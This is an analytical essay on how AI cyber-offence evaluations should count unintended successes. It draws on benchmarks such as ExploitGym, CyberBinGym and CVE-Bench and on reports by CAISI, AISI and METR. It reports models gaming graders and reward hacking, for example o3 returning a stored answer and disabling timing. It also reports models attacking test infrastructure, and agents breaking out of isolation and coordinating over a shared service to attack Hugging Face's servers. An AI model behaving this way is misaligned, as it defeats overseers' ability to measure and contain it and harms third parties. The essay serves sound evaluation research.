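Harding and Sharadin acknowledge in a footnote that for some harmful capabilities even one success may be worrying, so the threshold has to vary. But it can't drop to zero, since a program that prints random characters has some chance of printing a working attack. A sensible threshold depends on how many attempts an attacker could make, whether they could tell which one worked, and whether a failure would alert the defenders. The outcome formula includes these under resources.

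Defining capability in terms of trying also creates a difficulty. A model might refuse to attack a server but bring it down when someone asks for a "load test", causing the outcome without trying to. Philosophers discuss the same problem in cases like that of a woman who can dance, but not when she tries to, because trying makes her nervous. The usual repair is to say that she can dance if there is *some* action available to her such that she would dance if she tried to do it. Harding and Sharadin say that their account could adopt this amendment. The load test would then show that the model can take the server offline, and the account would move closer to the outcome reading.

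The philosophy of skill also supports the skill reading less than the reading's name suggests. One influential view in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that skilled people have "strategic control", meaning that they adapt their plans flexibly to their goals. By that standard, a hacker shows skill by abandoning a more elaborate plan on seeing that a server will collapse under load. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against dismissing a capacity because a model does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. Testers risk this mistake if they choose *r* only because a human expert would have taken that route.

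The Encyclopedia distinguishes abilities that involve control from the thin sense in which someone who rolls a six by luck was able to roll one. A burglar who accidentally falls through an open window has shown less ability than one who finds one by checking every window on the street.

### Three definitions of cheating

Evaluators usually call unintended success "cheating". Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement's validity. Whether a solution counts as cheating depends on what the evaluator intended. According to NIST, it doesn't matter whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have understood that its solution was unwelcome.

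Taken literally, this definition fits either reading, since an evaluator could intend to measure outcomes. In practice, CAISI applies the skill reading. Hamin and Edelman worry that models may score higher without improving at the skills an evaluation is meant to measure, and they classify the server crashes as cheating because the models did not exploit the specified flaw.

CAISI's two categories of cheating also use different criteria. In solution contamination, a model uses information that goes beyond what the testers intended and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting. Because this definition refers to conditions outside the test, someone who treats capability as a harmful outcome could use it too. In grader gaming, a model satisfies the grader without solving the intended task, whether or not the method would work elsewhere. The server crashes fall into this second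 category.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope for the task, or that the rules explicitly disallow, to reach a goal by a shortcut or other unintended solution. AISI does not use the term to imply deceptive intent. Common examples in its cybersecurity tests are searching the internet for solutions and attacking a system other than the target.

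This definition limits the routes a model may take without requiring a particular one. A model that found an unexpected flaw in the permitted target would not obviously be cheating. AISI is therefore closer to the outcome reading than CAISI is, but only within those limits, which real attackers have no reason to respect. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. It was cheating by AISI's definition, but it is also relevant to assessing the model's potential for harm.

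In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. For example, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Under its standard method, METR counts such attempts as failures. This is a strict version of the view that capability is a skill, because a success counts only if the model stays within the expected constraints.

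On ordinary software tasks, the outcome reading would usually give the same result as METR's rule of counting shortcuts as failures, because a customer who needs a working program gains nothing from one that merely passes hidden tests. In a cybersecurity evaluation, however, exploiting a bug in the surrounding system may be exactly what people fear. Even as a measure of skill, METR's rule can understate what a model can do, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Harding and Sharadin's procedure of discarding the attempt avoids assuming that the model lacked the skill, but it leaves less data.

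*CVE-Bench v2.0* also takes the skill reading. In it, ddkang writes that measuring offensive capabilities accurately requires stopping agents from succeeding "through shortcuts or legitimate paths that our evaluation doesn't capture". On the outcome reading, failing to capture a legitimate path is a defect in the evaluation.

### Why testers fix the route

The best reason for testers to prefer the skill reading is that they can compare and extrapolate scores earned by a fixed route. Suppose model A only ever tries the specified flaw and exploits it on 40% of test servers, while model B exploits it on 20% and overloads another 30%. The raw scores are 40% and 50%, so B looks more dangerous. But overloading would fail on servers that limit incoming traffic, where A would still succeed 40% of the time and B only 20%. NIST also raises a fairness concern, that loopholes in effect penalise models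 that stick more closely to the intent of their instructions.

The outcome probability also depends on conditions outside the model. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, it measures a wide ability, which depends partly on a person's surroundings, rather than a narrow one, which depends only on their internal constitution. If every company limited incoming traffic, model B would become less capable on the outcome reading, even though its weights stayed the same.

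Testers who know a model's skill at each route can allow for such changes. Let *w*ₖ be the share of real targets that are open to route *k*, and *s*ₖ the model's chance of success by that route when it is open. If the routes are independent and the model has time to try them all, then

outcome = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*s*₁)(1 − *w*₂*s*₂)…

Suppose half of all servers have a flaw that the model exploits 40% of the time, and 30% accept unlimited traffic, which lets the model crash them 90% of the time. The outcome probability is 1 − 0.80 × 0.73, or about 42%. If all servers limited their traffic, it would fall to 20%, which nobody could work out from the 42% alone.

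This is a good argument for recording skill separately for each route, but a weaker one for discarding the unintended routes. The formula covers only measured routes, so every route left out makes the estimate too low. Before a test begins, the routes its designers didn't think of are the most likely to be left out.

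## When the harm is real but the route was not the intended one

Suppose a model breaks into a test server through a hole that its testers did not know about. The argument for counting this as evidence of dangerous capability has four premises:

1. The purpose of the evaluation is to find out whether the model can cause some harm *E*.
2. An attacker doesn't care by which route the model causes *E*.
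3. The model caused *E* in the test.
4. What worked in the test would also work outside it.

If all four premises are true, the break-in is evidence that the model can cause *E*, even if the testers intended a different route. Premise 1 assumes that capability is defined by outcomes, so anyone who defines it as a skill will reject that premise. The other three concern attackers, tests and real targets, and may hold for some break-ins but not others.

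### ExploitGym's two counts

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counts intended and unintended break-ins separately. Each of its 898 tasks is based on a real flaw that developers had already repaired. The flaws come from ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL (520), the V8 JavaScript engine (185), and the Linux kernel, which controls the rest of the operating system (193).

For each task, the model receives the program's source code, a description of one flaw, and an input that triggers it. The input alone may only crash the program. The model has to turn it into an exploit, a working attack that runs code with privileges the model shouldn't have. A newly generated flag is stored where only code with those privileges can reach it.

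To block easy shortcuts, the researchers left out programs that let any user run system commands and removed the built-in functions of V8's test shell that could read the flag directly. Capturing the flag therefore counts as proof of unauthorized code execution.

To score a "success", the model must also satisfy an AI agent acting as a judge, which reads the transcript and the files the model produced and decides whether the model used the assigned flaw. A model that got in through a different flaw, or by reproducing a publicly known exploit, keeps its flag but doesn't score a success.

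Seven models attempted the tasks once each, with two hours per task. The researchers had switched off standard defences on the targets, and had special access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without the usual safety filters. *ExploitGym* gives both counts for every model:

| Model | Flags captured | Successes (assigned flaw used) | Flags removed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
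| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| All seven | 575 | 369 | 206 |

The rule removes 206 of 575 flags, or 36%, and changes how the models compare. Mythos Preview captured 16 more flags than GPT-5.5, a lead of 8%, but it has 37 more successes, a lead of 31%. At the bottom of the table, GLM-5.1 captured more flags than Claude Opus 4.7 but has fewer successes.

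Wang and colleagues read transcripts of the removed runs and found two patterns. More often, a model studying the assigned flaw found a more powerful one nearby, such as less careful input checking in neighbouring code, and switched to it. In rarer cases, the model concluded that the assigned flaw was not exploitable under the given conditions and looked for a completely different way in. Sometimes it read through the source code, and in a few runs it fed the program many generated inputs to see what broke.

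These numbers depend on the judge being able to tell one flaw from another. To check this, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs and set aside one that neither could decide. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all of the remaining 58, and a judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. For five of the models, both judges scored every captured flag. They agreed on 294 of the 313, and people settled the rest.

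Only the Claude judge checked the runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In the audit, it made two errors, both times accepting a run that had used an unrelated flaw, out of 28 such runs. If it erred at the same rate on Mythos Preview's runs, about five of the 157 successes should also have been removed. This is a guess based on two errors, but it suggests that Mythos Preview's lead in successes is, if anything, slightly overstated.

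### Premise 1: what the evaluation is for

The obvious objection is that ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a given flaw into an attack, not whether it can break into things by any means. Wang and colleagues make success their main measure partly because real software often contains several flaws, some easier to exploit than the assigned one, and models may already know about holes in older versions. They also argue that holding the flaw constant allows controlled comparisons between models and helps defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is.

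The point about defenders seems right to me, though only for defenders. A maintainer with a hundred bug reports wants to know which bugs an attacker could use. If a model gets in through a different hole, the maintainer learns nothing about the reported bug. Premise 1 is therefore false for that evaluation, and the break-in should not count.

The point about easier flaws is less convincing when the question is how dangerous a model is. If real software has some easy flaws, attackers will benefit from those too. The point does show that a flag count partly depends on how easy the targets' flaws are to exploit. But all seven models faced the same targets, so that alone cannot explain why one captured more flags than another.

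Validity, as Messick argued, depends on how people interpret a score, and designers do not control that. A benchmark built to measure a skill becomes a hazard evaluation once somebody uses it to decide whether a model is safe to release. A count that mixes assigned and unassigned flaws can be valid for that decision even if, as Hamin and Edelman would object, it no longer measures what the benchmark's designers wanted.

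Wang and colleagues partly encourage readers to treat the success count as a measure of risk. They place their work alongside evaluations of potentially dangerous capabilities and write that higher scores reflect stronger exploitation abilities or risks. But they also call the gap between flags and successes "an important capability signal in its own right", so they have removed from the success count something they regard as capability.

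OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results on 869 ExploitGym tasks but counts only exploits of the intended flaw, so readers cannot see how often GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, got in some other way. This omission had little consequence because OpenAI attached no threshold to the result. It kept the model below its "Critical" level largely because of a separate test that accepted any flaw. In that test, the model spent several days searching widely used, well-defended software for flaws and never produced a complete working attack.

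### Premise 2: whether attackers care about the route

Attackers often care which route they use. Someone stealing customer records wants to avoid setting off an alarm, and a method that works in a laboratory where nobody is watching may be useless against a company with a good security team. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found that the model still had limitations in operational security, which includes staying unnoticed. Routes also differ in cost, reliability and the number of victims they can reach.

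All of these, though, are properties of the harm or its price, and testers can write them into *E*. For example, they can change "steal the records" to "steal the records without setting off an alarm, for less than a thousand dollars". The only remaining difference is then whether the testers assigned the route, which an attacker would probably have no reason to care about.

The transcripts from ExploitGym fit this reply. When models left the assigned flaw, they usually did so because a nearby flaw gave them a more powerful or more reliable attack, and a human attacker would have switched for the same reason. Mythos Preview's counts of 226 flags and 157 successes don't measure how much noise an attack makes, so a worry about noise is equally a reason to be careful with both.

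The assigned flaw matters a great deal to one kind of attacker, someone whose chosen victim has repaired everything else. But the other routes are useless to this attacker because they would fail, so the problem lies with premise 4.

### Premise 3: whether the model caused the harm

A model can sometimes get the flag without breaking in. Testers also can't assume that a model will stay inside the test environment. OpenAI (2026) reported that in one ExploitGym run, models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face.

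Someone has to check how the model got the flag, but testers can ask whether the break-in was real without also asking whether it used the assigned flaw. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two questions. The change of rule is interesting because four of the researchers had also worked on ExploitGym.

CyberBinGym has 100 tasks. In each, the model gets two compiled versions of a program, one with a flaw and one in which developers have repaired it, but no source code or description. One score records whether the model found the repaired flaw, which it shows by producing an input that makes the old version fail but leaves the new one running. The other records whether it captured a flag from a running copy of the old version. A flag counted even if the model exploited a different flaw, but people read the transcripts and rejected any flag obtained by reaching directly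 into the test environment or by using commands the program already offers its users.

| Agent and model | Found the repaired flaw | Captured the flag by a real exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In 17 of the 26 successful runs, the differences between the two versions pointed to the flaw that the model then exploited. In seven others, the comparison influenced the search without revealing that flaw. In four of those seven, Codex judged the repaired flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a better one. ExploitGym's rule would have removed at least those four runs, although rejecting an unusable flaw and finding another is a large part of what attackers do.

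In ExploitGym, the testers supplied a description of the assigned flaw and an input that triggers it, so an attack using that flaw isn't entirely the model's work. A model that exploited some other flaw had to find it without this help, and in this respect its unintended success is better evidence of ability than an intended one. The exception is a model that remembered the flaw from its training data, which Wang and colleagues think may happen.

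### Premise 4: whether the attack would work outside the test

I expect most of the 206 flags to be questionable in cases where the harm is real but the route was unintended. Most of the 369 successes are also cases of this kind.

The main runs had standard defences switched off, but real systems usually have them on. Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that switching off deployed defences changes the capability being measured.

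Wang and colleagues partly tested this by rerunning, with defences on, the tasks on which models had succeeded through the assigned flaw. Successes fell from 369 to 69. Mythos Preview went from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4 from 54 to 3, and the other four models had no successes.

In one of its 54 successes, GPT-5.4 started with an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and, in 71 minutes, turned it into an attack that took control of the ordinary version. With the defences back on, the model could no longer run its own code. The run counts as a success because the model used the assigned flaw, even though premise 4 fails for the attack on any system with those defences.

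The objection is good, but it applies equally to assigned and unassigned flaws. The rerun covered only the successes, so it gives no survival rate for the 206 removed flags. If each model's removed flags survived at the same rate as its successes, Mythos Preview would keep about 20 of its 69 and GPT-5.5 about 16 of its 90. The true numbers could be lower if the models mostly found weaknesses that defences cover, or higher because the models often switched flaws to get a more reliable attack.

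Defences also don't stop every attack. Lee and Brumley left them all on and gave each model up to 300 turns per flaw. Mythos Preview still used 18 of 41 V8 flaws to run its own code. GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model, did so with only one, and only when using OpenAI's own command-line software. In CyberBinGym, Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that Codex had exploited and rebuilt them with common protections. Codex still exploited two of them. They caution that some of the drop came from ordinary variation between runs and from failures in delivering the attack.

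Safety filters raise a similar doubt. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 was blocked before its first action in 88.2% of runs and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest, so an ordinary user could not have repeated its attacks. But the filters also stop attacks on the assigned flaw, and hazard evaluations usually set safeguards aside to measure what a model could do without them.

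"Outside the test" also covers very different targets. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated attack on a corporate network, and the model completed all 32 steps in 7 of 10 attempts. The institute judged that it could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. That judgment is compatible with OpenAI's finding that the same model could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Premise 4 is a claim about a share of targets, and the two hard cases below depend on how large that share is.

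### A flood of data

In one of the CVE-Bench tasks in CAISI's logs, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formed request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server still responded, so the model passed.

CAISI reviewed 15 tasks in its own version of CVE-Bench. Models including Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini and o1 passed some of them without exploiting the assigned flaw, and several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks. These passes made up at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs, while passes by internet search made up 0.3% of the Cybench logs. The CVE-Bench share is substantial for such a difficult benchmark, since the best agents exploited up to 13% of the tasks on the original version.

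If *E* is taking a server offline, premises 1 and 3 hold. The server went down, and it would have gone down in the same way if GPT-4o had used the assigned flaw. Premise 2 is less certain because the routes require different resources. One well-made request takes almost no resources to send, while a flood uses bandwidth for as long as the attacker wants the server to stay down and is easy to see in the traffic records.

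Premise 4 is the problem. Flooding is one of the oldest attacks on the internet, and many server operators limit how much data a visitor can send or how fast. Larger organisations also pay for services that absorb floods. A neglected server at a small organisation might go down just as the test server did, but one at a hospital or bank with ordinary protection probably would not. So outside the test, the attack works mostly on targets that were already easy to take down.

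Before concluding that a model is dangerous because it can cause *E*, testers also need to know how much harder *E* would be to cause without the model, which the four premises leave out. Suppose the flood would work on a third of all servers. The argument then shows that GPT-4o can take down a third of all servers, but so can an amateur with free software. Google's threshold for cyberattacks, for example, concerns *additional* harm, and a model adds little when it does something its user could easily have done without it.

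CAISI was therefore right to discount these passes. The best reasons are that GPT-4o's attack would often fail and that almost anyone could carry it out. These matter more than the reason in CAISI's definition of cheating, which is that the model ignored the assigned flaw. Suppose a more capable model tries a flood, runs into a traffic limit, and then works out an unusual request that exhausts the server's memory while staying under the limit. It has still ignored the assigned flaw, and it might still be cheating under the clearer task rules that CAISI recommends, but the two better reasons for discounting its pass no longer apply.

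Testers can easily check this by putting an ordinary traffic limit on the test server and running the model again. If the model still takes the server down, premise 4 is much better supported.

### An old hole in old software

The other hard case is a model that ignores the assigned flaw and breaks in through another that has been public for years. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility when they write that models may already know about flaws in older versions of a program. Such a break-in may seem unimportant, since the model may only be remembering the flaw and anyone who has updated the software is safe from it.

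But every flaw that ExploitGym *assigns* is also in an old version of a program and has since been repaired. If age disqualified a flaw, it would disqualify all 369 successes too. Many people also haven't updated their software. Wijayadi and colleagues cite research showing that even critical systems stay unrepaired for months or years after a fix comes out. Their example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory. Almost two months after its disclosure in 2014, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were still vulnerable.

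Whether 3% is a lot depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to get into one particular bank probably won't find a hole that exists on only 3% of sites. An attacker who will settle for any victim can expect about three openings in every hundred sites, and a program can check a hundred sites very quickly. Premise 4 mostly fails for the first attacker and clearly holds for the second.

The share can also be much smaller than 3%. Benchmark builders often use old versions of programs, and some of the targets in CyberBinGym run only on an operating system from 2016. Programs that old may contain many holes that later versions have fixed. A model that gets in through one of them has shown it could break into real systems only if a fair number still run that version. Testers can look up how many do, which is more useful to know than whether the hole was the assigned one.

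What the model adds also matters. If a working exploit is already online, an attacker can download it, and a model that reproduces it only saves them some effort. But many repaired flaws have no ready-made exploit, so an attacker has to build one. Comparing the old version of a program with the repaired one shows where to look. On 20 CyberBinGym tasks, access to the repaired version raised Codex's exploit rate from 10% to 25%.

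Wijayadi and colleagues write that exploiting a patched flaw has traditionally taken considerable expertise and often days or weeks. Codex spent an average of $28 and about two hours per task and exploited 20 of 100 programs, or roughly $140 per working exploit. At that price, a patched flaw remains dangerous until people install the patch, and a model that can exploit it adds a good deal to what an unskilled attacker could do.

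ExploitGym's judge removes a flag whether the model copied a public exploit or found an unassigned flaw and built an attack on it from scratch. Wang and colleagues don't report how many removals were of each kind, but the patterns they describe in the removed runs involve models finding flaws for themselves.

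## When the shortcut leaves the target untouched

The models that captured ExploitGym's flags through an unintended flaw still attacked the target. Models also pass hazard evaluations, or try to, without attacking the target. They fake the result, find the answer already written down, or attack the test itself. These shortcuts don't show that a model can do the assigned task, but some are more worrying than a legitimate pass would have been.

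### A score without the effect

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The grader compared the program's output with a correct answer that it had already computed. o3's program searched for that stored answer and returned it. It also disabled a step that the grader needed to measure running time, so the program seemed correct and almost infinitely fast. o3 had included an ordinary version of the calculation in case the program found no stored answer, but the score did not measure how fast that version was.

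METR found cheating of this sort in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, though it may have missed some. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times as high. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and METR used different scaffolding.

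If the feared capability is speeding up AI research, these runs are not evidence of it on either the skill reading or the outcome reading, because o3 did not produce a faster program by the intended route or any other.

A test of whether a model can break into software can be faked if it relies on the model's own exploit to report success. Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT A VALID EXPLOIT*, had three models write proof-of-concept exploits, short programs that demonstrate a flaw, for 20 real flaws in Java software. A program counted as a success if it ran without an error and printed a marker word meant to show that it had triggered the flaw.

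In half of the experiments, the models also received traces showing how an attacker's data might travel through the software, and their programs had to reach the dangerous step at the end of one of these traces. Gezgin and colleagues then compared the code each successful program had run with the known location of the flaw.

| Model | Successes without traces | Of these, reached the flaw | Successes with traces | Of these, reached the flaw |
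|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 20 | 8 | 13 of 20 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 17 of 20 | 9 | 13 of 20 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 of 20 | 5 | 5 of 20 | 4 |

Without traces, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had the most apparent successes but the fewest that reached the flaw. Averaged over the six set-ups, 44% of the apparent successes never reached the flaw.

An exploit that doesn't use the known flaw may still be valid, because it may use a different one, as many did in ExploitGym. Gezgin and colleagues therefore also inspected the programs by hand and judged 71.5% of them invalid. The paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of the successful exploits or of all exploits, successful or failed. Only the first reading would mean that most of the apparent successes were false.

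In the paper, some programs went wrong by producing the harmful result directly, without going through the vulnerable code. Others imitated the vulnerable library instead of calling it, or used one of its ordinary features and presented that as an attack. The errors didn't always come from the models that wrote the exploits. A language model had also written a description of each flaw as guidance, and a quarter of these descriptions were unrelated to the flaw.

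The older view rightly treats exploits like these as spurious successes, both because they would fail against any real system and because they bypass the ability that the test is supposed to measure. ExploitGym's flags are better evidence because each one sits on a separate target that the model has to get into, whereas in the Java study the model itself wrote the program that reported success.

### An answer found ready-made

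Cybench's challenges come from past competitions, and competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards. CAISI found four passes in which a model had looked up the solution online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag, and submitted what it found.

Such passes made up only 0.3% of the Cybench logs, a figure NIST gives as a lower bound. Attempts to get a flag without solving the challenge were much more common. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess the flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

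The models' use of the internet seems a poor reason by itself to discount the four passes. Real attackers look things up all the time, and a published attack on a real system is useful to anyone who finds it. But a walkthrough can contain the flag as well as the method. The flag stands for whatever an attacker is after, such as a company's customer records, which a published attack on the company's software wouldn't include. A model that carries out the published method on the target has done what many attackers do, but one that just copies the flag has skipped the only part that would do harm.

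CAISI's definition of solution contamination covers only information that would not be available in the realistic setting, so it allows some shortcuts. What is realistic depends on the task. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs that models have to repair, and o3 passed two of its tasks after looking at a later version of the software in which people had already fixed the bug. That is contamination in a test of repairing software, because a programmer facing a new bug has no fixed version to look at. In a test of attacking software, the same lookup is ordinary research, because many systems stay unrepaired after a fix comes out and attackers can often study the fix.

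A model can use a published walkthrough to copy the flag or to learn the steps of the attack. Testers can distinguish the two by changing the flag before each run. If GPT-5 still passes, it can at least follow published instructions. How much danger this adds depends, as with other old flaws, on how many systems are still vulnerable and what people could do unaided. Testers can also cut off internet access, which stops models from copying flags but may understate what they could do for an attacker who lets them search.

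### An attack on the test itself

A model can also go after the machinery of the test, such as the computer it runs on, the surrounding network or the grader. AISI searched its records of five models on cybersecurity tasks for attempts to cheat and found that all five had tried, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with an attempt:

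| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to search the records may have missed some attempts. The rates also combine acts as different as an internet search and an attack on the system the tested model runs on.

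These rates also count attempts rather than successes. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating remains in the published results. The most serious attempt, on the accidentally unsolvable task, failed to get past AISI's security, so that run showed that the model would attack AISI's own systems but not that it could succeed.

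OpenAI's security failed in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

From July 7, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents at once. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, but they shared a service for installing software, and some began leaving messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

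According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They used login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on July 19, the day the company noticed suspicious activity.

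An agent's ExploitGym score would have been uninformative whether it passed or failed. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which let them calculate the right one for any task without attacking anything. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so an agent that submitted a calculated one would have passed. An agent that spent its whole budget attacking Hugging Face and submitted nothing would have failed, even though it had helped break into the company's servers.

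The break-in is stronger evidence of danger in general than anything in ExploitGym's results. Nobody had switched off Hugging Face's defences to make the test easier. The attack also happened outside the test, so nobody has to estimate whether it would work there.

But a large group of agents carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. Some agents ran for days, and OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it provides for customers. The incident is also consistent with OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself, since a different model carried out most of this attack. These facts do little to reduce concern about misuse, because a well-funded attacker could also run hundreds of agents.

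### Whether cheating shows competence

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that security tests differ from those in other fields, where gaming an evaluation is only bad behavior. Security tests measure a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in its environment, so cheating and competence are "expressions of the same underlying capability". If they are right, breaking out of the test might be about as good evidence of capability as passing it.

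Their own paper contains a good reason for doubt, which is that breaking the test environment can be easier than solving the task. In their example, the target is a carefully checked encryption library on an ordinary Linux machine, and escaping the test environment may be easier for a model than finding a flaw in the library. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports an extreme case in which an agent scored 100% on six benchmarks without solving a single task. Such scores are mainly evidence that the tests were weak.

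A break-out is therefore stronger evidence of hacking ability when the test environment is harder to escape. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model can break into well-defended systems, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that 90% of models with this ability would break out of a flimsy test environment, as would 60% of models without it. A break-out then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability only to 27%.

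Perhaps 30% of able models might break out of a well-defended environment, compared with 1% of the others. A break-out would then multiply the odds that a model is able by 30, raising the probability from about 20% to 88%. If the model stays inside, the probability falls only to 15%, because most able models would also have stayed inside.

Agents at CAISI took the flag from a stray configuration file, which is close to the flimsy case, while the OpenAI incident is close to the other. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment beforehand, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws, then got into the live systems of a company that had nothing to do with the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues' claim is convincing for break-outs that would have been difficult for a skilled human attacker, but not for those that a tester's carelessness made easy.

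ExploitGym gives a rough indication of how far success against weak targets carries over to stronger ones. When Wang and colleagues switched the standard defences back on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. The models stayed in the same order, but anyone who had seen only the results on weak targets would have greatly overestimated all three on defended ones, especially GPT-5.4. The models were attacking the targets they were assigned, so this is only an analogy for attacks on the test itself, but the same caution about extrapolating to stronger targets seems to apply.

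In AISI's tests, the more capable models did not try to cheat more often. Mythos Preview, which captured the most flags in ExploitGym, had the lowest rate of attempted cheating, and GPT-5.4, which captured less than a third as many, had the highest. These rates don't count against the idea of a shared capability, because Abdelnabi and colleagues' claim is about how well models would cheat, not how often they would try.

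A proper test would tell several models to break out of the same environments and then compare those results with the models' success against defended targets. None of these studies did that. CAISI's walkthrough cases weakly suggest a shared capability, since both models that found solutions online were among the newer and more capable ones it had tested, but four successful internet searches are very little evidence about hacking.

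### Whether the scoring rule encouraged the agents

ExploitGym counts a flag only if the model used the assigned flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, its designers estimate that about 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited with that flaw. The designers didn't intend this, since it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited, but it left many agents with a task they could not pass by the permitted route.

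OpenAI told the agents to use only the assigned flaw and said they would fail if they used another approach. Some agents also found the benchmark's published paper and code, which describe a judge that reads transcripts. They concluded that a calculated flag would not be enough and spent days looking for ways to make it seem that they had got the flag properly. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that, as they understand it, OpenAI had never implemented this judge.

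There is good evidence that the unsolvable tasks mattered. OpenAI found that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

Some of the tasks that were never solved may be very hard rather than impossible. The 22% is also lower than the designers' 30–40%, perhaps because OpenAI's grader accepted flags that models had captured through other flaws.

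The evidence about the scoring rule comes from the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had language-model agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack around the hour when the most newcomers arrived. Of the 100, 97 expressed an interest in learning about the grader or gaining access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30%.

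These numbers are rough. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and no time to check the classifications closely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, for their analysis.

OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. If OpenAI is right, the scoring rule matters somewhat less, since an agent with an unsolvable task would look for a solution under any rule. But OpenAI also reports that many agents were still working on Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because of what they had concluded about the grader. So under either account, the rule prolonged the attack.

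There were also other causes. In May, during training runs unrelated to ExploitGym, an agent attacked the same software service because a spreadsheet task depended on links it could not open. Another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the internal model's training runs because it sometimes earned a reward. As in ExploitGym, the agents in the May cases had a blocked task, but they had no rule about the intended route.

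Most agents with unsolvable tasks also stayed off the message board. If OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, more than 4,000 had a task that no model had ever solved. Only about 1,200 agents in total used the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use it.
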